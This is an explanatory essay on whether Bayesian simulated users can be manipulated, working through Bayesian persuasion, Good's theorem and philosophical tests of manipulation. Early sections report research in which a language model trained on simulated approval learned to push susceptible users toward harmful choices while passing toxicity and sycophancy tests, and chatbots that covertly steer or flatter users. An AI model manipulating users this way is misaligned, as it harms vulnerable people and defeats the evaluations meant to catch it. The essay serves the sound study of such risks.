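# Whether Bayesian Rational Simulated Users Can Be Manipulated

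## What is a simulated user, and what would it mean to manipulate one?

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person when developers train or test an AI system. It receives the system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a list of recommended videos, and responds roughly as a person might, with a reply, a click, a rating or a change of opinion. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) recounts that early simulators for dialogue systems followed rules, with a goal and an agenda of pending actions determining each simulator's next move. Neural networks later replaced some of these rules, and researchers now often ask a language model to play the user. Other simulated users consist of a few equations. The best known of these is the Bayesian user, which revises its beliefs by the rules of probability and then takes the action that serves it best.

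Whether such a user can be manipulated matters in practice because researchers use simulated users to test whether an AI system learns to manipulate people. Such a test can detect only the kinds of influence that the simulated user can respond to.

### Why researchers simulate users

Much AI training rewards a system for what people do in response to it, such as clicking, watching longer, or pressing a thumbs-up button. A system can increase that reward by serving people better or by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a system that can choose whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want them and rates the first one at minus 100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at plus 100. Over any horizon longer than two steps,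 a system that maximizes Bob's total rating, with each item rated by his preferences at the time, will convert him.

Something similar happens in language model training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a safety-trained model and rewarded it when simulated users approved of its answers. In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and some approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the others proper advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or validate what the user says) often showed no marked change. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback does not represent real users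 in general, but their argument holds if even a small minority respond this way.

It would be unethical to run that experiment on people. Even for recommender systems, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites the high cost of collecting data from real users with an unsafe system, and the risk of side effects. Researchers do study covert influence on volunteers, within limits. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues had a Google model pursue a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health, across nine studies with a total of 10,101 participants. They consider it indefensible to induce real harm in such a study. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) kept to non-extreme harms and told participants afterwards about the hidden incentive. Human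 experiments therefore stop short of the outcomes that worry people most. They are also expensive, which is the main reason *SimulatorArena* (2025) gives for using simulators to evaluate ordinary chatbots.

Simulation is also useful for studying manipulation. A researcher can't observe a real person's preferences directly, and learns about their beliefs only by asking. When she simulates a user with equations, she specifies both, so she can check whether the user ended up mistaken or worse off.

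Simulated users may not behave like real people. When a language model plays the user, it can also spoil comparisons between chatbots. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports that two copies of one persona, each facing a different version of a chatbot, can drift into behaving like different people. If the second copy is happier, the second chatbot may be better, or its user may have become easier to please. A user defined by equations avoids this problem because it starts every run with the same beliefs. But to write the equations, the researcher has to choose a specific theory of how people form beliefs, and that theory may be wrong.

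### How a Bayesian user changes her mind

The Bayesian theory needs four ideas, and one small example will carry them. A woman wonders whether a vaccine is safe. Before she consults a chatbot she gives "safe" a probability of 0.5. This is her prior. The chatbot then passes on a favourable headline. How far this should move her depends on the likelihood of such a headline in each case, that is, how probable it is if the vaccine is safe and how probable if it is dangerous. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, set these two numbers at 3/5 and 2/5 in their simulations, which makes each headline weak evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales:

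P(safe | headline) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

The result, 0.6, is her posterior, and it becomes her prior for the next message. A second, independent favourable headline would raise her belief to about 0.69.

Her choice also depends on how much she values each outcome. Say that a safe vaccination is worth 10 to her, a dangerous one is worth −14, and declining is worth 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. At her prior, vaccination has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 14 = −2, so she declines. After one weak headline raises her belief that the vaccine is safe to 0.6, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 14 = 0.4, so she accepts.

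### Three assumptions in one phrase

The label "Bayesian rational user" packs together three assumptions, and a simulated user can satisfy one of them without the others.

The rational simulated user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which governs only how she calculates them. A boundedly rational user departs from the rule, for instance by growing more confident when someone repeats a claim she has already taken into account.

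She has a correct model of the sender, the party that chooses what she sees. She needs one because Bayes' rule uses the probability of receiving the message, which depends on how the sender selected it. Suppose the chatbot in the example looks at two headlines and passes on a favourable one whenever there is one. At least one of the two is favourable with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the vaccine is safe and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it is dangerous. A user who knows the chatbot's habit and sees a favourable headline therefore puts the probability that the vaccine is safe at 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.64), or about 0.57. Vaccination then has an expected utility of about −0.4, so she declines. A user who thinks the chatbot picks headlines at random puts the probability at 0.6 and accepts. Both users apply the rule correctly to the same true headline, but only the first is an informed Bayesian user, meaning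 that her model of how the sender selects messages is correct, or at least includes the truth among the possibilities she weighs. The other is a naive Bayesian user, because her model is false.

The simulated user has fixed preferences and chooses whatever best satisfies them. The chatbot's messages can change her estimate of the danger but not how much she minds being ill, so the values 10 and −14 stay the same.

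Published simulations differ on all three counts. Chandra and colleagues first simulate a user who updates perfectly but believes a sycophantic chatbot is impartial, and later add one who suspects the sycophancy. The user's preferences hardly matter because she takes no action in the model, and Chandra and colleagues treat 99% confidence in a falsehood as the danger point. In the 2022 recommender simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the user's preferences change with what she sees. The users in the therapy experiment were language models given instructions, and nothing guarantees that they satisfied any of the three.

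Whether a Bayesian user can be manipulated depends on which of the three assumptions hold. If all three do, a sender can influence the user only through information. This can still be effective. In the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion, a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. If the second assumption fails, the sender can influence the user much more. Chandra and colleagues claim that their ideal reasoners mark an upper limit on how robust we can expect people to be. This is plausible for the informed user but doubtful for the naive one, since a suspicious person who calculates badly may well resist a flatterer better than a perfect calculator who trusts him.

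### Four tests of manipulation

Manipulation has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing notions along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it acts with intent, how covert the influence is, and whether the influence does harm. The first two describe the system. For the simulated user, four tests cover most of what people mean by manipulation.

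*Truth.* A sender fails this test if the user ends up further from the truth than she would have been without the sender. The test matches philosophical accounts that treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. The comparison should use averages over many runs, because a single bad outcome can be due to chance. In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, even an impartial chatbot occasionally leaves a user sure of something false because the evidence happened to point that way.

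Under the welfare test, a user is manipulated if, by her own preferences, she does worse than she would have done without the sender. Carroll and colleagues take this comparison from a definition of harm by Richens and co-authors. It is unclear what "without the sender" should mean, since people also change when nobody manipulates them, and the comparison is harder still if the user's preferences change. In the recommender simulations, a system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time, and a short-sighted system scored 5.71. By the preferences users started with, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The two ways of scoring give the same result for a user with fixed preferences, so simulating such users is convenient but hides the risk that a system will change what users want. The test also misses some cases. The Stanford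 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people disagree about whether well-meant nudges manipulate, and that showing a nudge benefits its target does not settle the disagreement.

Under the hiddenness criterion, a user is manipulated when she is unaware of how the sender influences her. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation this way, as influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are counterexamples, because they can be manipulative but are hard to overlook. The criterion is also hard to test with human subjects, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes. It is easier to test with a simulated user, because researchers can compare her model of the sender with the sender's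 actual rule. But even a user who knows the rule by which a chatbot leaves things out may not know what it has left out on a particular occasion.

*Bypassing.* The influence goes around the user's reasoning or impairs it.

The tests on truth and welfare concern the outcome for the user, and the others concern the process that led to it. Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish the harm in a manipulative process from the harm in its outcome. One reason to measure both is that, in their experiments, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed what people believed or did.

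Some ordinary manipulation falls outside all four. Emotional blackmail, for example, can be open, honest about the facts and aimed at someone who is thinking clearly. The philosopher Robert Noggle, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. If he is right, it doesn't work on a user who always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

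### Must manipulation bypass reason?

Philosophers have mostly focused on contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, according to Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025). The most popular result is the bypassing test, under which manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. Akbulut and colleagues use a version of it. In their definitions, a rational persuader supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence and lets the other person weigh them, while a manipulator deliberately bypasses or degrades the other person's capacity to reason. Cohen thinks the test is too broad. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview influences the interviewer without offering any reason, but people wouldn't normally call that manipulative.

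Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, objects that the bypassing test also leaves too much out. He defines the rational capacities as the abilities to revise one's beliefs in accordance with logic, to weigh options against one's beliefs and values, to adjust to new information, and to act on the resulting judgement. The Bayesian user is programmed to have roughly these capacities, and no message can switch them off. She also has no bias to exploit. In one of Gorin's cases, a doctor steers a patient away from a treatment by telling her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. A Bayesian user would draw the same conclusion from either statement. Under the bypassing test, then, she cannot be manipulated by definition, so a researcher who found no bypassing in simulations would learn nothing about the AI system.

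The result depends on reading "subvert" as damaging her reasoning. Gorin also considers a wider reading, on which rational capacities are meant to guide a person toward what she really has reason to do. A sender who gives a flawless reasoner misleading evidence does interfere with that guidance, but on this reading the test becomes roughly the same as the tests about truth and welfare.

Gorin rejects the wider reading too, with a case he calls Trust Me. A man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months, and spends that time winning your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily verify. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You had good reasons for everything you came to believe, but Gorin argues that if you later read the man's journal, you would rightly conclude that he had been manipulating you. Manipulators choose reasons for their effect,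 so they will use good ones when those work.

A defender of the bypassing view can reply that this example combines a bad intention with a harmless influence. The four tests partly support this reply, because you are no further from the truth, you are no worse off, and your reasoning is intact, which leaves only the hidden purpose. Whether a hidden purpose is enough for manipulation depends on whether manipulation is something that happens to the target or an attitude of the person influencing them. The second view has some force for AI systems, because a chatbot trained on approval selects its answers by their effect on the user, and the quality of the reasons it gives changes its reward only through that effect.

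Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, ask whether rational persuasion can itself be wrong, which avoids having to define manipulation. They count an influence as rational persuasion if the persuader brings someone to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, she adopts it because she recognizes those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. They argue that such persuasion can still have features that make other kinds of influence wrong: it can induce a mistake, do harm, interfere with autonomy, treat the target as less than an equal, or come from someone who has no business persuading her. By "wrong" they mean wrong unless other considerations outweigh it. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, replies that the online setting is what makes rational persuasion wrong.

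One of their examples fits the Bayesian user closely. Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed, but she wants him to think it is open and will not lie. She tells him that the shop is normally open at this hour, that the current time is within the opening hours on the sign in the window, that it is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. All of this is true, and Charles concludes that the shop is open.

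A Bayesian user in his place could do the same. The opening hours are real evidence, and if he thinks Daphne would have mentioned a locked door, her silence is evidence too. His reasoning works throughout, so she has not manipulated him by the bypassing test. She has by the other three, because he believes something false, is about to waste a walk, and does not know what she is trying to do. If he did know, he would still give weight to the opening hours, but he would no longer treat her silence as evidence that the door is unlocked.

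## How far can a sender move a Bayesian user who knows how the sender works?

Charles would have been harder to fool if he had known exactly how Daphne chose what to tell him. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a sender can influence someone who has that knowledge. The influence is often large, but it has a strict limit, which for simple decisions can be written as a single fraction.

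### The model

The model has a sender, a receiver (here the user) and an unknown fact about the world, which economists call the state. Events happen in this order:

1. The sender and the user start with the same prior.
2. The sender chooses a signalling rule, which fixes how probable each message is in each state. The user sees which rule he has chosen.
3. The rule produces a message that depends on the actual state.
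4. The user applies Bayes' rule and arrives at her posterior.
5. She takes the action with the highest expected utility. If two actions tie, she takes the one the sender prefers.

The sender can only choose the rule. He cannot pay the user, threaten her or change what she wants. He commits to the rule, meaning he fixes it before he learns anything and cannot alter or hold back the message afterwards. He does not need to learn the state himself. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who does not know a patient's illness but chooses the test, and so chooses how the result will depend on the illness. The paper uses "information design" as the general name for influencing people by choosing what they will learn. Bayesian persuasion is the case with one user and a committed sender.

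### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the just verdict and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30%.

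The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, but he must by law report the full outcome. His best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. For 1,000 defendants, the results are as follows.

| | Report: "guilty" | Report: "innocent" | All |
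|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Innocent defendants | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Judge's probability of guilt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 (prior) |
| Verdict | convict | acquit | |

The judge convicts 600 people although she knows that only 300 are guilty. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

The fraction 3/7 comes from the judge's threshold for convicting. If the investigation returns "guilty" for a share x of innocent defendants, her posterior after that report is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x), which is at least 0.5 only if x is at most 3/7. If x were higher, she would stop acting on the report and the prosecutor would get no convictions. At exactly 3/7 she is indifferent between the verdicts, so the tie-breaking assumption determines her choice. The assumption matters little, because the prosecutor could set x slightly below 3/7 and lose almost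 no convictions.

The judge is certain of her decision when she acquits, but only barely persuaded when she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that optimal signals have this pattern in a wide class of cases. For example, a car salesman might admit to some customers that a car is not for them. This makes his recommendation credible to the others, ideally just credible enough that they buy.

### Why the average belief cannot move

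The prosecutor cannot convict more than 60% because of a constraint on the judge's beliefs. For any message s, Bayes' rule gives the first line below, and adding up over all messages gives the second:

P(s) × P(guilty | s) = P(s | guilty) × P(guilty)

Σ P(s) × P(guilty | s) = P(guilty) × Σ P(s | guilty) = P(guilty)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all the messages a guilty defendant might produce add up to 1. So the user's possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to her prior, a requirement Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Little (2023) explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that if the user expected a message to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

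Bayes plausibility is also the only constraint. If a set of posteriors averages to the prior, some signalling rule produces it, and the sender can calculate the rule by running Bayes' rule backwards:

P(s | state) = P(state | s) × P(s) / P(state)

The probability of reporting "guilty" when the defendant is innocent is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before. The sender can therefore choose the distribution of the user's posterior beliefs directly, instead of choosing messages, as long as those beliefs average to her prior.

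How much the sender gains depends on how the user's actions respond to her beliefs. If a donor gives a charity 100 dollars times her probability that it is effective, a fundraiser can't raise her average donation by choosing what information she gets, because her average probability stays the same. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her probability of guilt reaches 0.5. If it starts at 0.3, he loses nothing when the evidence lowers it to 0, since she would have acquitted anyway, and those cases let him raise it to 0.5 in others while the average stays at 0.3.

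### Finding the best rule on a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best signalling rule with a graph. The horizontal axis is the user's belief μ, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the sender's expected payoff v̂(μ) when the user acts on that belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 from 0.5 upwards.

A rule that produces two posteriors picks out two points on this graph. The sender's average payoff is the height, directly above the prior, of the straight line joining them. To find his best rule, imagine stretching a string tightly over the top of the graph. The string follows the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph, and its height at the prior is the most he can get. Finding this curve is called concavification. In symbols,

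V(μ) = sup { z : (μ, z) ∈ co(v̂) }

where co(v̂) is the set of all points that one can reach by averaging points on the graph. For the prosecutor, the string rises in a straight line from the corner at (0, 0) to the edge of the step at (0.5, 1) and then runs flat. On the rising part V(μ) = 2μ, which at a prior of 0.3 gives 0.6. The two ends of the line are the judge's two posteriors.

If the graph is concave, the string lies on it and the sender can do no better than stay silent. If it is convex, he should reveal everything. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist can commission a study for a politician who will choose a policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist should commission either a study that reveals the whole truth or none at all, depending on how closely his aims agree with the politician's, except in one borderline case where the choice makes no difference. However,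 industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the audience is not fully rational, though they allow that lobbyists may be unable to commit or that real payoffs may differ from the example's.

### The limit for a yes-or-no decision

The prosecutor's 60% is an instance of a general formula. Suppose there are two states and the user takes the sender's preferred action if her belief reaches a threshold t. Her prior p is below t. Let q be the probability that the sender gets her to the threshold. Beliefs at or above t contribute at least q × t to her average belief, and the other beliefs contribute at least zero. The average has to equal p, so q × t ≤ p, and therefore

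q ≤ p / t

If p is already at or above t, she takes the action without any persuasion and the limit is 1.

This limit can be low or high. If the judge convicted only at 0.9, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of cases, and his investigation could wrongly accuse only 1 in 21 innocent defendants. Someone who gives a conspiracy theory a probability of 1%, and would act on it at 50%, will act on it at most 2% of the time. But the woman deciding about a vaccine, who would decline it without the chatbot, starts at 0.5 and accepts at 7/12, so the limit for her is 6/7, or about 86%. A committed chatbot could reach it by always sending a favourable report if the vaccine is safe and sending one 5/7 of the time if it is dangerous.

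A similar calculation gives a limit on how often an informed user becomes confident of something false. When she is at least 99% sure of a claim, the claim is false at most 1% of the time. If she starts at 50% and the claim is false, no sender has more than a 1/99 chance of bringing her to 99% confidence in it. Chandra and colleagues used 99% confidence in a falsehood as their danger point, so an informed user in their setting should rarely reach it.

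### Why sending the message in steps does not help

Spreading persuasion over many turns and adapting each message to the user's last reply gives a chatbot no advantage over sending a single message if the user is Bayesian. Azrieli and Das (2025) note in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that sequential information is never valuable to the sender in the classic Bayesian case.

The reason is Bayes plausibility again. After the first message the user's beliefs average to her prior, and after the second they average to her belief after the first. Her final beliefs therefore average to her prior, and a single message could have produced the same distribution. Suppose the prosecutor first commissions a report that moves the judge from 0.3 to 0.4 with probability 3/4 and otherwise clears the defendant, then another that moves her from 0.4 to 0.5 with probability 4/5 and otherwise clears him.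 The probability of a conviction is 3/4 × 4/5, or 60%.

The prosecutor can't beat the 60% limit by choosing when to stop testing either. Suppose he orders tests one at a time in open court and stops as soon as the judge would convict. Each test points to guilt with probability 0.6 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if not, like the headlines in the vaccine example. Starting from a belief of 0.3, she will convict once incriminating tests outnumber exonerating ones by three, which raises her belief to about 0.59. If he always keeps testing until she would convict, he eventually convicts every guilty defendant and 8/27 of the innocent ones, or about 51% of all defendants. This is less than 60% because the last test takes her belief past the threshold for conviction, and the extra certainty doesn't help him. The calculation assumes that the judge sees every test. If he could hide unfavourable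 ones without her suspecting it, she would no longer be an informed user.

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that a sender achieves no more by sending evidence in two steps than in one whenever the user's updating rule is "divisible", which roughly means that she ends up with the same belief whether the evidence arrives together or in pieces. Bayes' rule is divisible, and so are some other rules. With some biased users, however, sending evidence in steps does help the sender.

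### Free information cannot make her worse off on average

The judge would not do better by refusing to read the prosecutor's report, even though it is misleading about 300 innocent people. The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem behind this result in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931.

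Suppose a user can make a free observation before she acts. For each action j and each possible result k, let f(j, k) be the part of her expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is k and she takes action j. If she doesn't look, she has to take the same action whatever the result would have been, so the best she can get is the maximum over j of Σₖ f(j, k). If she looks, she can choose the best action for each result separately and gets

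Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side can't be smaller, because after looking she can still take the same action every time. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best for every result. The statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem in the 1950s. If adding noise to information source A can reproduce source B, every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with A, whatever her preferences.

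The judge is right 70% of the time with the prosecutor's investigation, since of 1,000 defendants she convicts 300 who are guilty and acquits 400 who are innocent. She would have been right just as often if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone. The investigation does contain information, and complete information would have let her decide every case correctly. But the prosecutor has designed it to make her just willing to convict without making her any better off for convicting, so he takes the whole gain.

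Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that even a small amount of evidence from another source would increase the judge's payoff, because the report "guilty" leaves her exactly undecided between convicting and acquitting. A sender who expects her to have such evidence would design his report differently. According to Bergemann and Morris, a sender has less influence over people who already have information of their own.

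Ahmed and Salow dispute the theorem in *Don't Look Now*, arguing that gathering free information before deciding is rational only when it is a way to make one's action depend on the answer to a question. *Can free evidence be bad?* concludes that the theorem does not hold for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by a single probability. Neither objection applies to the judge, who has exact probabilities and whose decision to read the report does not change the facts or the payoffs.

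A more practical limitation is that the theorem is about averages, calculated with the user's own probabilities before she sees the message, so a particular report can still lead her into a mistake she would not otherwise have made. Even so, Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude from their results that people whom persuasion systematically harms may not be fully rational.

### Is the judge being manipulated?

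The prosecutor moves the judge's belief closer to the truth on average. If we score guilt as 1 and innocence as 0, the average squared gap between her belief and the truth falls from 0.21 to 0.15. The judge still makes 300 wrong decisions, but they are now convictions of innocent people rather than acquittals of guilty ones.

By her own preferences, the judge is no worse off than she would be with no investigation, because she minds the two mistakes equally. But she is 30 percentage points less accurate than she would be with an investigator who wanted to inform her.

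His influence is also open. She knows his rule and his motive, and she knows that half of the 600 are innocent, though not which ones. His scheme works through her reasoning and would fail if she reasoned badly enough to ignore the report.

By all four tests, with no investigation as the baseline, the sender has not manipulated the judge. Many people would still feel that he had. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the receiver as understanding that the sender chose the information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". This may be because manipulation is an attitude of the sender, as Gorin's example of the would-be liar suggests. The four tests also consider only the user, and in cases like the judge's, where the user doesn't mind, the people with most reason to complain are third parties, here the 300 innocent defendants.

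### What the limit depends on

The limit of p / t depends on the user updating by Bayes' rule, knowing the signalling rule and having a threshold that the sender can't move. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender does at least as well in their model, where the sender commits to a signalling rule, as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. A sender who can't commit therefore faces the same limit but may be unable to reach it.

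A sender may also persuade less than he could because he does not know the user's prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors pushed for as many convictions as possible, 20% of defendants are guilty. If they pushed for as few as possible, 70% are. To be safe, he should assume 20% and choose an investigation that accuses every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. This guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%. If 30% of defendants are actually guilty, the rate is 47.5%, when he could have achieved 60%.

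#### Different priors

The results so far assume that the sender and the user share a prior. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops this assumption. Both sides still apply Bayes' rule and understand how the experiment works, but they openly disagree about how likely the states are. The user's posteriors still average to her prior under her own beliefs, but not under the sender's.

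In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. He gives these values probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. The politician gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects 1.1. Each knows what the other believes. She would expect a pilot study that revealed the exact benefit to lower his effort. Her best study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort drops to 1.5. If it is not, he still thinks 2 is much more likely than 1, and he raises his effort to 1.83. The politician gives this second outcome a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it 0.6 and expects 1.7, the same as before.

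When the sender and the user have different priors, the sender can bet on outcomes that she considers likelier than the user does, but the disagreement does not expand the set of beliefs she can produce. Alonso and Câmara show that the sender can gain from persuasion for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three states, the user's action equals the user's expectation of the state, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action.

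If the sender's prior is accurate and the user's is not, the user can do worse by listening to the sender. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty but the judge believes it is 40%. The prosecutor can then accuse all the guilty defendants and two thirds of the innocent ones, and an accusation will still raise her belief in guilt to 0.5, which is enough for her to convict. She convicts about 77% of defendants, compared with at most 60% if she had the true prior. She expects to be right 60% of the time whether or not she reads the report, but she is actually right about 53% of the time if she reads it and 70% if she ignores it. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which guarantees only that reading the report won't lower her expected accuracy as calculated from her own prior.

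Her average belief nevertheless moves towards the truth, from 0.40 to about 0.38. This fits a result in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019). Roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects better information to bring the other's belief closer to his own prior. Simulations can easily miss this kind of harm. If the program draws the state from the user's prior, her prior is correct by construction and the harm cannot occur.

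#### Weaker commitment

Commitment is the most disputed assumption in the model. Without it, the prosecutor could say whatever he liked after seeing the evidence. He would say "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing from the word and ignore it. Little proves more generally that a sender cannot persuade a user at all if he can send any message without penalty, she cannot verify it, and he cares only about getting her to do more of what he wants. Little thinks that models with commitment have mostly yielded technical insights and are poorly suited to explaining most of what we observe in campaigns, partisan media and lobbying.

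Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that commitment is common in some settings. American prosecutors have to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, medical journals require researchers to register trials in advance, and schools fix their grading policies before they see students' work. The sender also doesn't need to promise full disclosure. If he can withhold results but not fake them, and the user knows which investigation he ran, the possible outcomes are the same as with full commitment. A chatbot resembles a committed sender insofar as its developer fixes its weights before the conversation, but this helps only if users know how those weights make it respond.

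Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender who is only sometimes bound by the signalling rule he announces. The message follows the rule with some probability, which they call credibility. Otherwise the sender sees the state and sends whatever he likes. The user can't tell which has happened.

In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports on the economy. The firm initially gives a good economy a probability of 1/2. It invests 2 if that probability is at least 3/4, nothing if it is at most 1/4, and 1 in between. With full credibility, the leader commissions a vague report and gets an average investment of 1.5, while the firm's expected profit is 1/4, no more than without the report. If credibility falls to 2/3, the vague report no longer convinces the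 firm to make the large investment, so the leader has to commission a fully accurate report to make up for her possible interference. Average investment falls to 1.33 and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3, an effect they call productive mistrust. If credibility is any lower, even an accurate report is not convincing enough, and investment drops abruptly to 1. Such drops are common at intermediate levels of credibility but rare close to full credibility, so the results for a fully committed sender usually still hold approximately when credibility is slightly less than full.

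In the same calculation for the prosecutor, he always reports "guilty" when he can interfere. If credibility is at least 4/7, he can make the official investigation accurate enough to compensate, and he still gets a conviction 60% of the time. Below 4/7, interference alone produces too many false accusations for the judge ever to convict.

At exactly 4/7, the official investigation has to be perfectly accurate. It convicts 30% of defendants when nobody interferes, while a prosecutor who interferes convicts all of them. The 60% is the average of these two rates, weighted by the probability the judge gives each case. Similarly, some users are informed only in the wider sense that they include the truth about the sender among the possibilities they consider. For such a user, the limit of p / t holds on average over all the senders she might be facing, but a sender she considers fairly unlikely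 can do much better.

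## Can a Bayesian user be harmed by true information?

Free information can harm a Bayesian user, even though she never expects it to. Good's theorem rules out only expected harm, which is a loss she can foresee before the message arrives by averaging over all the messages she might receive. She can still suffer actual harm, which is a loss in a particular case, given how things really are.

Suppose the woman deciding about the vaccine reads one headline picked at random. She will accept if it is favourable and decline if it is not, so she values the headline at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 before reading it. But there is a 20% chance that the vaccine is dangerous and the headline is favourable. In that case she accepts, loses 14, and would have done better not to read it.

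That headline was true but pointed the wrong way. A user can also come to harm through information that is both precise and correct.

### A correct report that leads to the worse option

*How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, doubts that anyone can define manipulation well enough to stop an AI system from doing it. A manipulator will simplify, leave things out and stress some points over others, but so will an honest adviser who knows more than you. According to the post, the only difference seems to be whether you understand the situation better at the end. A commenter whom the post calls David, almost certainly the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, replied that better understanding is not enough to rule out manipulation.

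In his example, a user chooses between options A and B. She expects A to return 1 and B to return 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true average returns are 1/2 and 2/3, so she is too optimistic about both but ranks them correctly. Then someone shows her many true observations of B and none of A.

| | Return she expects from A | Return she expects from B | Her choice | What she really gets |
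|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | B | 2/3 |
| After | 1 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |

If individual returns vary around the true average with a variance of 1, four typical observations are enough to bring her estimate of B below 1.

The information was worth having, judged in advance. She gives B a 16% chance of returning less than 1, and learning B's exact return would let her switch to A in those cases. This raises her expected return from 2 to about 2.08. She also expects about one switch in three to be a mistake, as this one was, because A may turn out to be even worse than B.

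She now knows more about B and no less about A, but her choice depends on whether B is better than A. B is better, and the probability she gives to that has fallen from 76% to 37%. A researcher would record an improvement if they scored a simulated user's beliefs about each option separately, but damage if they scored the comparison. The truth test is therefore more informative when it is applied to the question the user is about to act on.

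The harm also depends on stopping before she sees observations of A, since those would lead her to lower that estimate to 1/2 and go back to B. According to the post, an AI system can manipulate people through the order in which it presents true facts, even if it presents all of them. This can happen to a Bayesian user only if she acts or stops listening partway through, because once she has heard everything, her beliefs don't depend on the order.

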